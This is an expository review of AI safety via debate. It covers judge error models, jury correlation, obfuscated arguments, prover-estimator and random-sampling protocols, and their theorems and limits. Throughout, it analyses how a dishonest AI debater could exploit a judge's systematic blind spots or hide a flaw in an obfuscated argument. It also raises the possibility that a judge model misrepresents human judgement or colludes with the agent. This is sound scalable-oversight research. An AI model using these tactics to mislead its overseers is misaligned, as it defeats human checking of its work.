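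In their counterexample, the judge must choose between two options, and the right choice is worth one point. The judge starts out preferring the wrong one. A piece of information that is easy to provide would correct this, but an equally easy reply would change the judge's mind back. A further answer would settle the matter correctly, but whoever provides it must give up 100 points. Nobody will do that to gain one point, so whoever tells the judge the truth at the start can expect to lose a point when the misleading reply arrives. The first copy therefore says nothing, and the judge makes the wrong choice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss can never be greater than the number of points needed to defend the right information. In this example, that limit would be 100 points, although the decision is worth only one.

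## Random and systematic errors by the judge

A judge's error is random if it varies when someone asks the same question again, and systematic if it repeats. A tired judge who misreads a 6 as an 8 makes a random error, and will probably read the number correctly the next time. Demski's judge makes a systematic error by approving every route that an AI calls "peaceful". Random errors are much less of a problem for debate, because developers can average them out and debaters can't predict them.

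### What repetition can fix

Suppose a judge gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others. If developers ask 11 times and take the majority answer, they get the right answer about 75% of the time, and if they ask 101 times, about 98% of the time. One person's 101 answers wouldn't be independent, but developers can ask different people or restart an AI judge so that it has no memory of its earlier answers.

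Suppose the judge is right only 40% of the time on some question, perhaps because of a common misconception. The majority answer out of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time. So an error can be systematic even if the judge sometimes avoids it, as long as the judge's most likely answer is wrong.

Training also averages out random errors. If the judge picks the wrong winner at random in 20% of debates, a debater who deserves to win gets the reward 80% of the time and a liar 20%. Honesty is still rewarded more often, so training still pushes debaters towards it, though more slowly.

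Averaging a judge's votes doesn't remove its systematic errors. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long answers even when eight votes were averaged. Human judges have biases too. When Liu and colleagues gave one side rhetoric that targeted known biases, human verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points.

### A liar with 300 questions to choose from

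Suppose a judge is systematically wrong on 1% of questions, and whether the judge is wrong on one question is independent of the others. A liar can steer the debate to any of 300 leaf questions. The chance that the judge is wrong on at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

So a judge who is right 99% of the time, but whose errors are systematic, gives the liar something to exploit in 19 debates out of 20. If the errors were random, every question would carry the same 1% risk of a wrong answer, so the liar would gain nothing from choosing among them and would win about one debate in a hundred.

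Making the judge a little more accurate doesn't help much. To bring the liar's chance of success down from 95% to 5%, the judge could be wrong on only about one question in 6,000.

A real judge's errors probably cluster, because a judge who misunderstands one question is likely to misunderstand others like it. If the 300 questions were so alike that the judge got either all or none of them wrong, the liar's chance would fall to 1%. But a liar who could also choose the topic would look for topics where the judge's errors cluster.

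The liar has to know where the judge's errors are, and it learns this in training because every verdict reveals something about the judge. Kovařík and Carey compare this to finding a bug in the judge. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, also warned in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer arguments towards the judge's blind spots. Similarly, in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect that when AI systems do research and people's approval shapes their training, the mistakes that remain will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

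### A theorem for noisy judges

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that debate works when the judge's errors are random. It represents the judge as a probabilistic oracle that answers yes to each question with a probability fixed for that question, so its answers to the same question can vary.

In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher gives the AI a plan, which is to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the results statistically. People can disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so the result depends partly on noisy human judgement. Alice carries out the plan while Bob checks her work. Each time the plan calls for a human judgement, such as whether a certain study is flawed, they do the following:

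1. Alice states how likely a person is to say yes, for example 75%.
2. The debaters draw a random number between 0 and 1, and record a yes if it is at most 0.75. To make the draw fair, a separate copy of each debater supplies a number, and they add the two and drop any whole part. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either number is random, so is the result, and neither debater can rig it.
3. Bob either lets this stand or stops the debate and disputes Alice's probability.

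If Bob disputes it, many human raters answer the question. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never disputes anything, the plan's final result stands.

Bob's challenge tests only whether Alice has correctly predicted the raters' answers, so they don't have to agree with each other or be sure of their answers.

However, Alice might cheat slightly on many probabilities, for example by shifting each of 1,000 by a tenth of a percentage point. Bob would need an enormous poll to expose any one of these shifts, but together they might change the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a limit on how much small changes in the probabilities can affect the plan's result. Let δ be the largest difference between two judges' probabilities of saying yes to the same question. A plan is K-Lipschitz if replacing the actual judge with any other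 judge changes the probability that the plan ends in yes by less than K × δ.

The size of K depends on how the plan combines answers. Suppose it needs all 100 answers to be yes. If each yes becomes 99% likely instead of certain, the chance of getting all 100 drops to 37%, and K for this plan is 100. If the plan instead takes the majority of 101 answers, each of which is yes 90% of the time, K is only about 2. Li and colleagues use a related measure, fractional block sensitivity, for how easily a few false sub-claims can flip a conclusion.

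Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any K-Lipschitz plan, an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, whatever the opponent does. If developers repeated the debate 101 times and took the majority result, it would be right at least 98% of the time. The number of questions for the raters is proportional to K² and doesn't depend on the length of the plan. For a plan with T steps, this substantially reduces the raters' work only if K is well below √T.

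The constants are very large. Even when K is 1, the protocol in the paper requires measuring a probability to within 1/600 and asking raters the disputed question about 20 million times. The theorem is useful for showing how the work required grows, but nobody could use the protocol as it stands.

The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues makes an important improvement on the original, because the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computing, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. But it assumes that debaters can predict human answers very accurately, and that a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument.

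The theorem doesn't protect against systematic errors. If three-quarters of people wrongly see a flaw in a good study, then 75% is the correct probability for Alice to state, and the debate reproduces their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could work with a judge who gives wrong answers to a limited set of questions.

### Letting Bob overwrite some of the answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to handle a judge who makes systematic errors. It represents the judge as a function H, which takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer.

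Debate is a shortcut for a much longer computation, in which the judge would answer every leaf question in a decomposition tree. But if the judge makes systematic errors, even the full computation can go wrong, unless it includes enough different questions to get around them. Irving thinks this is a demanding requirement. He would rather start with a computation that is safe when the judge makes no systematic errors, and then protect it against such errors by changing the computation or the rules of the debate.

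Irving assumes that the judge, H, is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up. Nobody has to know which questions H gets wrong. If developers know that the judge is unreliable on some subject, Irving hopes they can deal with that separately.

Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may mark any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate calls for the judge's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace that answer with any other.

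Letting Bob change the judge's answers to an ε-fraction of the questions is deliberately unfair to Alice. If the judge's errors fit within that fraction, an honest Bob can correct them all, so Alice can't win with a false claim that relies on them. But a dishonest Bob can make correct answers wrong. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that would survive errors in any ε-fraction of the answers.

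As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. Alice claims that most of 300 tests of a new battery succeeded. The judge assesses each test separately and would count 180 successes. If the judge has wrongly passed 60 failures, only 120 tests really succeeded. Bob corrects those 60 answers, and Alice loses because her claim is false. But if all 180 successes are real, Bob can change 30 of them to failures. That leaves 150 successes, exactly half, so Alice loses although her claim is true.

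The rule gives the same result in these two cases because the judge's answers are the same. To be sure of winning, Alice needs at least 251 successes in the judge's view, so that she still has 151 after Bob overwrites 100. The rule therefore increases soundness but reduces completeness.

Bob can't write out a list of marked questions, because it would need an entry for every possible question. Irving borrows a solution from cross-examination. At the start, the developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and later ask Cliff whether he rejects a given question. They reset Cliff each time, so he can't adapt to the debate. They also ask him about a random sample of questions from μ, to check that he doesn't reject too many.

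However, Cliff must work out in advance which of a vast number of questions to reject. Irving would like Bob to make these choices gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how to arrange this, because different branches can lead to the same question. He is also less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. The rule could then cover only sets of errors that a debater can describe efficiently.

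### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters ask

A judge's error rate depends on which questions the judge has to answer. Irving contrasts a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, with the distribution debate induces, which consists of the leaf questions that come up once debaters have learned to play well.

A judge might be good at everyday arithmetic but think that a price that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up where it started. (It ends up 1% lower.) Perhaps one in 500 of the questions this judge normally gets is like this, so the judge is right 99.8% of the time. But if liars can win with such questions, debaters will learn to end their arguments on them, and the same judge might then be wrong on half of all leaf questions.

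Bob's rule could handle this judge. If μ describes ordinary questions and ε is 1%, Bob can mark every question about prices that rise and fall. But he can also mark every question on any other rare subject, including subjects the judge understands perfectly.

If μ instead describes the leaf questions, Bob has less power over subjects that are rare in ordinary life but common in debates. But it is then much harder to believe that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the leaf questions, since debaters look for the judge's errors. Developers can observe the leaf questions by running the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural distribution. With either distribution, the limit on errors is still an assumption.

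In a comment on Irving's essay, Wei Dai gives an example in which Bob's power over rare subjects makes debate fail. Suppose the judge is an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually halt, and the debate is about one particular program. If μ gives every program the same weight, the programs relevant to this one make up a tiny fraction, so Bob can overwrite the judge's answers about all of them. Even if the judge was faultless before Bob's changes, Alice would struggle to win unless she could prove her claim without the judge's help.

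Wei Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was and noted that it assumes Bob chooses what to mark after seeing the question. Bob does so in the version with Cliff. Irving replied to the comment but didn't address this example. The problem it raises seems serious, because people mostly want powerful AI systems to help with specialised questions, which are rare in any natural distribution. Alice has a better chance if she can support her claim with many everyday questions, because these make up too large a share of μ for Bob to overwrite.

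Wei Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but for many important questions, nobody has a list of correct answers to compare with the judge's.

Irving suggested two approaches. Developers can compare the judge's usual answers with more accurate ones, which they can sometimes get by spending more, for instance by giving a team of experts more time. This requires knowing μ, which he admits is hard. Where they can't do this, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving says this second option "isn't amazing".

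Both approaches have limits. Comparison with experts reveals only errors that experts don't share, and it takes a lot of checking. By the same arithmetic as before, experts would have to check about 300 random questions and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. With the second approach, developers learn how much protection they can add before the system stops being useful, but this may be less than they need. For example, the system might stop being useful at an ε of 0.5% when the judge is wrong on 2% of questions.

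Another commenter wanted a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired or rushed, and many of these mistakes are close to random. A single number ε doesn't distinguish them from errors caused by manipulation, which can go in a direction the manipulator chooses.

### What the safety case assumes about judges

Buhl and colleagues base their safety case on four main claims about an AI agent that does research in a sealed data centre: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, the game rewards correct answers, the agent stays about as honest after deployment, and the few errors it still makes can't cause a disaster. The second claim depends on the judge, because playing well leads to correct answers only if the judge rewards them.

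An AI model would do most of the judging by imitating people, so Buhl and colleagues need to assume a limit on people's systematic errors and another on the model's systematic departures from people's judgement. These errors can add up. If people are wrong on 1% of questions and the model disagrees with them on another 2%, the model may be wrong on 3%.

They don't require a limit on random errors, because they expect these errors to cancel out during training. This is reasonable for the average reward, but the errors may take a lot of training to cancel out. Lechner and colleagues showed that, in some problems, each wrong verdict can lead to many mistakes by the debaters.

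Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to support the assumption about people. In mathematics, developers can compare people's verdicts with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well may not be as good at judging research plans. In areas without known answers, developers can only check that verdicts look sensible and that judges don't fall for known biases. These checks wouldn't reveal biases nobody has thought of. It's also unclear how low the error rate has to be.

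The main worry about the judge model is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training. Developers could test whether the model can deceive in this way, but a sufficiently capable one might be able to. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They hope better tools and a better choice of human judges will help, and they suggest letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to get wrong.

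The same problem affects the final check on the agent's work. Before anyone uses a paper from the data centre, a version of the model debates it several times, and the paper has to pass every time. Suppose each debate wrongly passes 20% of faked papers. If these errors are random, a faked paper passes five debates in a row only 0.03% of the time. But if the debates always miss a certain kind of fake, papers of that kind pass all five.

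Buhl and colleagues can't tell where the training signal fails, so they assume that every remaining error does as much damage as it could. They rely on the data centre's isolation and regular resets to keep that damage small. The safety case therefore covers only settings that can tolerate a few bad errors.

### When a jury helps

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines using several judges to counter the systematic errors of a single judge. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries might reduce that risk. Voudouris said in his talk that juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated.

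The example of the liar with 300 questions shows how much this matters. In the table, every juror is systematically wrong on 1% of questions, and the jury decides by majority vote.

| Who judges | Questions the majority gets wrong | Chance that a liar finds one among 300 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1% | 95% |
| Three jurors with independent errors | 0.03% | 9% |
| Five jurors with independent errors | 0.001% | 0.3% |
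| Any number of jurors who share half their errors | At least 0.5% | At least 78% |

When jurors' errors are independent, a jury protects against systematic errors much as repetition protects against random ones. Each juror makes the same mistake every time, but the others outvote them. When all the jurors share half of their errors, the jury can't outvote that half, so the liar would still have a 78% chance of winning against a thousand jurors.

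A jury can also be worse than a single judge. If most people get a question wrong, adding jurors makes a wrong majority more likely, just as repetition does with a single judge. Voudouris warns that combining votes can amplify an error.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the effect of correlation. Suppose n jurors each have an error rate e, and the average correlation between two jurors' errors is c. The variance of the share of jurors who vote wrongly is then

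e(1 − e) × [1 + (n − 1)c] / n.

If each juror is wrong 10% of the time, the variance of a single juror's error is 0.09. Averaging nine jurors with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.01, so a wrong majority becomes very unlikely. If the correlation between jurors' errors is 0.5, the variance can't fall below 0.045, however many jurors there are. If the correlation is 1, adding jurors doesn't reduce the variance.

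Correlated errors are a particular concern with AI jurors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems' errors may be more closely correlated than people's because the systems share weights, data and training methods. In *SLMJury*, the best models shared most of their mistakes, and the best jury of three beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points. Carro and colleagues also found that larger panels of the same model didn't help when most members held the same false belief.

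People share errors too. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues use this as an example of how a whole field can go wrong. A larger jury of physicists from that time would have been no more likely to reject the aether. Physicists eventually corrected the mistake through new experiments and a new theory.

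According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial that judges remain reliable on the worst claims a debater can steer towards. Training debaters against a jury changes which claims those are, because lies that exploit one juror's weakness no longer win. Debaters will instead learn to exploit the weaknesses that most jurors share.

If most jurors think a price that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% is back where it started, adding an accountant to the jury won't change the vote. If the jurors could confer, the accountant could explain the mistake, but the others might talk the accountant out of the right answer. Voudouris, Witte and Akata list deliberation among their open questions.

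## Arguments that survive a few wrong steps

A judge can correct an error only if somebody points it out. In experiments where people debated physics questions, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being the bad one, which gives the judge no specific error to correct.

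Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits the claim in two by picking a number X and saying that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. Bob can run a primality test, a quick calculation that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, so he knows that Alice has said something false. But to say which half is wrong, he would have to know where a factor lies, and if he could always tell, he could factor the number. After about 2,000 splits, the debate would reach a single candidate, which the judge could check by division. If Bob guessed at every split, he would almost never arrive at a real factor.

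Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge. Bob could explain that checking the proof behind a primality test is much easier than factoring, so if his proof had a mistake, Alice should have found it. They worry more about arguments in ordinary language, where the judge can't see that difference.

### A recipe for hiding a flaw

They also give a general recipe, which is clearest in formal logic. Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks another claim, A, that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and makes two statements:

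- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of the statements is false, but which one depends on A, and nobody knows whether A is true. Alice can split each statement the same way, using a new coin-flip claim each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 statements. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Questioning Alice doesn't help, because she doesn't know which one is false either.

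In ordinary language, a dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that an honest debater might plausibly make and that has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She asserts it, argues that her answer follows from it, and repeats the process. Either she ends up defending something true, or she collects enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Two honest argument trees from the physics debates already had around 30 nodes when the debaters had expanded less than half of the tree. The largest disagreement at the leaves was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, a level that Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

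As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could make an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes said the team hadn't tested this systematically. So the experiments show that obfuscated arguments are possible in ordinary debates, but not how often a skilled opponent would fail to find the flaw.

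Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if random checking would be likely to expose it if it were wrong. The argument must either be small enough to check thoroughly or be robust, meaning that it is correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers another approach, in which Bob tests whether Alice could know what she claims. Bob makes up a related problem whose solution only he knows, and challenges Alice to solve it. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask her whether the product has a factor below X. If she does no better than chance, the judge has no reason to believe her about RSA-2048. This works only for some kinds of problem, since Bob can't always make up one whose solution he knows. Most later theory has relied on robust arguments instead.

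### Estimating where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator, and each round goes like this:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob states how likely each sub-claim is to be true. He can make an estimate depend on earlier sub-claims in the list.
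3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That sub-claim becomes the current claim for the next round.

The judge checks whether Bob's new estimates fit the one he gave for the claim that Alice has just split. If they don't, Alice gains points if she predicted the direction of his error correctly and loses points if she got it wrong. In the last round, the judge decides whether the current claim is true and compares the answer with Bob's estimate. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor every round, so catching Bob in a late round can make up for everything Alice lost earlier.

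Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with eight steps, exactly one of which is false. Bob says the conclusion has no chance of being true, but each step is 87.5% likely. These probabilities are consistent because Bob doesn't treat the steps as independent. If they were independent, all eight would be true about 34% of the time. Instead, if the first step is true, Bob gives the second a 6/7 chance. The chance keeps falling as more steps prove true, to 1/2 for the seventh and zero for the eighth, which must be false if the first seven are true.

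Alice picks a step and says that 87.5% is too low. For simplicity, suppose the judge can check the step immediately. Seven times out of eight it is true and she gains 0.125 points. The other time it is false and she loses 0.875. On average she gains nothing, and the same is true if she says the estimate is too high. She could come out ahead on average only if she knew more than Bob about which step is false, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't.

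A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true claim. Take the rocket that is safe only if all twenty of its valves are sound, and suppose they are. Bob says the rocket is unsafe because exactly one valve is faulty, and gives each valve a 95% chance of being sound. He is completely wrong about the rocket but only five percentage points off on any valve Alice could pick. With 100 valves he would be off by one point, and honest Alice would gain almost nothing by exposing him.

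Honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, in which small errors about the sub-claims can't change the conclusion much. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For the rocket, ρ is 20. If ρ were 4, Bob would have to be at least 25 points off on some sub-claim to be 100 points off on the conclusion.

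If there is a stable argument and Alice can answer all its sub-claims, answering honestly guarantees her a minimum average score, whatever Bob does. If she often answers wrongly, Bob can keep her average score below that minimum, and he needs only somewhat more computing power than she does. So in equilibrium Alice answers nearly all questions correctly. This result holds on average over some range of questions, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. It is also only a Stackelberg guarantee. Bob's best reply depends on Alice's strategy, so developers would need to update him several times for each update to her.

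The proof shows that a good, reasonably small Bob exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to train him. It constructs his strategy by a form of gradient descent that needs the true answers at every step, so training would have to find him some other way. The bound on his size also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each split, by a factor of 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

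### Which arguments are stable?

Without stability, the protocol loses completeness but keeps soundness. A debater still gains nothing by lying, but an honest debater may not be able to earn the reward for a true answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness rather than safety.

A stable argument provably exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. The construction combines the evidence by majority vote, so a few bad pieces can't overturn the result. But the judge needs some reason to believe that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving aren't sure that people can tell. For example, ten newspaper articles that seem independent might all repeat one press release.

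In a comment, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness, since a judge can easily be safe by distrusting every argument that might be obfuscated. She wants a way to accept the honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones. Stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

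Irving agreed, and Barnes seems right that this is a large gap. It may matter less for mathematics, where debaters can write proofs that a computer checks line by line. But many practical questions also depend on every part being sound. A claim that a law is harmless, for instance, is false if a single clause is harmful. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power by placing a few key phrases in the laws he drafted.

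Barnes sees two ways forward. Obfuscation might be rare in practice, because debaters usually have a compact, stable argument for whatever they know. Alternatively, a new protocol might detect whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there was one. For example, an expert can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma in the proof of a primality test is right, but can't tell which range of numbers contains a factor. A judge who could recognise this difference could trust the long proof without trusting the claim about factors.

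The protocol also assumes that Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should perhaps be able to see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is a stronger model, the guarantee no longer holds.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models with this protocol. They used Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters to debate questions about long passages of text, with larger commercial models judging the leaves. The training didn't work. In the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and Alice barely changed from her starting model. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

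Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, and that good incentives in theory don't automatically produce good behaviour in training. That general warning is reasonable, but their experiment provides little evidence about capable models. They list model size among its limitations, used only shallow trees, and didn't test obfuscated arguments. If a model can't split a claim sensibly, it fails before the incentives can make a difference.

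### Drawing a sub-claim at random

Li and colleagues use a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments and prove a stronger guarantee. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and answers each one, and under the rule her answers must support her claim. If Bob can show that the split is too sensitive to a few errors, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he draws one sub-claim at random and the debate continues on that, until it reaches a question that is not split further. The judge answers only that question, and Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

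In their example, an AI agent has written a social science paper and must defend one of its statistical assumptions. The rule is to accept the assumption if most of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, two thirds, qualify. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he checks one of the 66 at random, he has slightly more than a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one.

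If Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, a single false claim is enough to change the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

| Papers Alice says qualify, out of 99 | Fewest lies if the conclusion is false | Fractional block sensitivity, ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

The last column follows from dividing the first by the second. For two thirds of a large number of papers, ρ is 4.

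Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to any rule for combining sub-claims. Give each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q), where the weights in every such set add up to at least 1.

In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get zero. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ, the same ρ as in the definition of a stable argument. Any set of lies large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

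For a claim that needs every one of its sub-claims, ρ is the number of sub-claims, so the rocket again has a ρ of 20. The debaters would set a limit on ρ in advance. With a limit of 4, Alice couldn't use the 20 valves as a single split, or use the 50 papers. An argument that one doubtful judgement can overturn has little value, and Li and colleagues consider the limit a natural restriction when each sub-claim depends on fuzzy human judgement.

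### How often Bob catches a lie

Completeness is easy to prove. Suppose Alice can find a decomposition tree in which every split stays within the limit, and can correctly answer every question in it. If she follows it honestly, her answers always support her claim, Bob can never show that a split is too sensitive, and the judge agrees with her at the leaf, so she wins whatever Bob does.

If her original answer is false, she loses with a probability of at least

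ρ^−d,

where d is the number of splits between the original claim and a leaf. To see why, suppose her current claim is false and she passes both checks. Some of her answers to the sub-claims must be false, because correct answers would have led to the correct conclusion. Reversing exactly those false answers would change the conclusion, so together they have a weight of at least 1, and Bob picks one with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Alice now has to defend another false claim, and the same thing happens at the next split. If Bob hits a lie all d times, she reaches a leaf with a false answer and the judge rules against her.

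This holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters. Bob follows the same sampling rule against every Alice and never needs to work out which of her answers are false. This removes the original PSPACE proof's assumption that Bob can locate the flaw, which obfuscated arguments exploited. For a simple majority vote, a short computer program could play Bob's part.

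However, Bob usually misses the lie. With a ρ of 4 and three splits, he might catch a lie in only one debate out of 64. Developers can make up for this by repeating the debate, which still takes much less work than checking the whole tree. If every split had 99 sub-claims, that tree would have 99³ = 970,299 leaves. But the number of repetitions grows quickly with depth. At ten splits, the same ρ could require more than a million debates for each lie caught.

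Repeated halving does no better. Each time Alice says that a sum is right because both halves are right, ρ is 2. With a million numbers, Bob might catch a lie no more often than when he chose halves at random in the original protocol. Random sampling helps only when the argument can tolerate some error at every split.

Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, no other protocol can do fundamentally better. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees the whole tree and can ask for human answers to leaf questions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the leaf questions are different, a checker who asks m questions can tell a true claim from a false one with an advantage of at most m × ρ^−d. The proof relies on the fact that there is always some set of leaves that the checker rarely looks at and whose answers, if reversed, would change the conclusion.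 With a ρ of 4 and three splits, a checker must ask at least 63 questions to be right 99% of the time.

The limit counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. If Bob can predict the judge's answers and goes through all 970,299 leaves, the judge has to answer only one question. The limit also assumes that human judgement is a black box. Li and colleagues think further progress will require relaxing this assumption, though they don't expect anyone to "read the code" of a human judge.

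Bob's job is so mechanical that a second debater may be unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study protocols with only one AI, partly because they doubt that developers can count on two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful. The AI proves that it carried out a computation correctly, and the supervisor spot-checks a few of the human judgements the computation relied on. This works if reversing a small fraction of those judgements would not change the result. If that fraction is 1%, the most efficient version needs on the order of 100 spot-checks, however many judgements there were in total. When a result depends on every judgement being right, the supervisor has to check them all.

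Chen, Kalai and Xi think it is natural to require this kind of robustness, since people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes can overturn means little. They suggest creating it by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Their results suggest that the robustness of the argument matters more than the contest between debaters. Debate still has one practical advantage, because the single AI needs a complete specification of the computation from the start, while Alice can work out her tree as the debate goes along.

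### What the judge still has to get right

Li and colleagues' theorem defines the true answer to a leaf question as whatever the judge says, so it cannot represent a judge who is wrong. It also assumes that whenever the agreed rule accepts a split, correct answers to the sub-claims lead to the correct conclusion. The rule may reject a good split that is hard to verify, but it must never accept a bad one. For example, a majority vote of physics papers would have failed this requirement when most physicists believed in the aether.

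Charlie Steiner, a commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, asked about a judge who rates every negative-sounding claim as improbable and every positive-sounding one as probable. Since Alice writes the sub-claims, she can word them to exploit this bias. Bob can either predict the judge's biased answers and contradict himself, or give accurate estimates and disagree with the judge. Steiner thought Bob would lose either way. Irving didn't offer a defence within the protocol, and called systematic bias "a big issue" that needs more work.

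A robust argument does not protect honest Alice from the judge's mistakes in this protocol, because the judge answers only one leaf question per debate. If that answer is wrong, she loses, however much extra evidence she had. By contrast, if 66 papers out of 99 qualify, a judge who checked every paper could wrongly reject 16 of them and still reach the right conclusion.

The following numbers are illustrative, not a published result. With a ρ of 4 and three splits, Bob reaches a lie in only one run out of 64 in the worst case. To catch a lying Alice with 99% probability, developers then need 293 runs, since (63/64)²⁹³ is just under 1%. If a single loss disqualifies Alice, an honest Alice survives all 293 runs when the judge never errs, but has only about a 5% chance (0.99²⁹³) of surviving when the judge gives a random wrong answer at 1% of leaves.

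The obvious remedy is to allow Alice some losses. With this judge, an honest Alice loses 1% of runs and a lying Alice loses about 2.5%, including some she loses by mistake.

| Rule | Honest Alice passes | Lying Alice passes |
|---|---|---|
| 293 runs, one loss disqualifies | 5% | 0.05% |
| 293 runs, five losses disqualify | 83% | 13% |
| 2,000 runs, 33 losses disqualify | More than 99% | Less than 1% |

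So a threshold can still work despite random errors, though it takes about seven times as many runs. Training doesn't need a threshold, because random errors average out. But honest Alice wins 99% of runs and the liar wins 97.5%, so it would take many debates for this difference to show.

A threshold fails if the judge's errors are systematic and a debater can look for them. For example, if Bob can choose the sub-claims, he can lead every run to a leaf where the judge wrongly rejects Alice's answer, and Alice loses all 2,000 runs despite being honest. Developers can easily prevent this version of the problem by having a program draw the sub-claims at random.

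That doesn't stop Alice, because she writes the sub-claims. Suppose every split has 99 of them and she always says that 66 are true. To defend a false claim through three levels of splits, she needs at least 17 false sub-claims at the first level and 17 under each false sub-claim at the next two. That makes 17³ = 4,913 false leaves out of 970,299, or about 0.5%. If she can choose them so that the judge gets them all wrong in her favour, she never loses because of a lie, and no threshold will separate her from an honest debater. The judge could still be right about more than 99% of the leaves, so a 1% limit on errors of the kind Irving assumes wouldn't rule this out.

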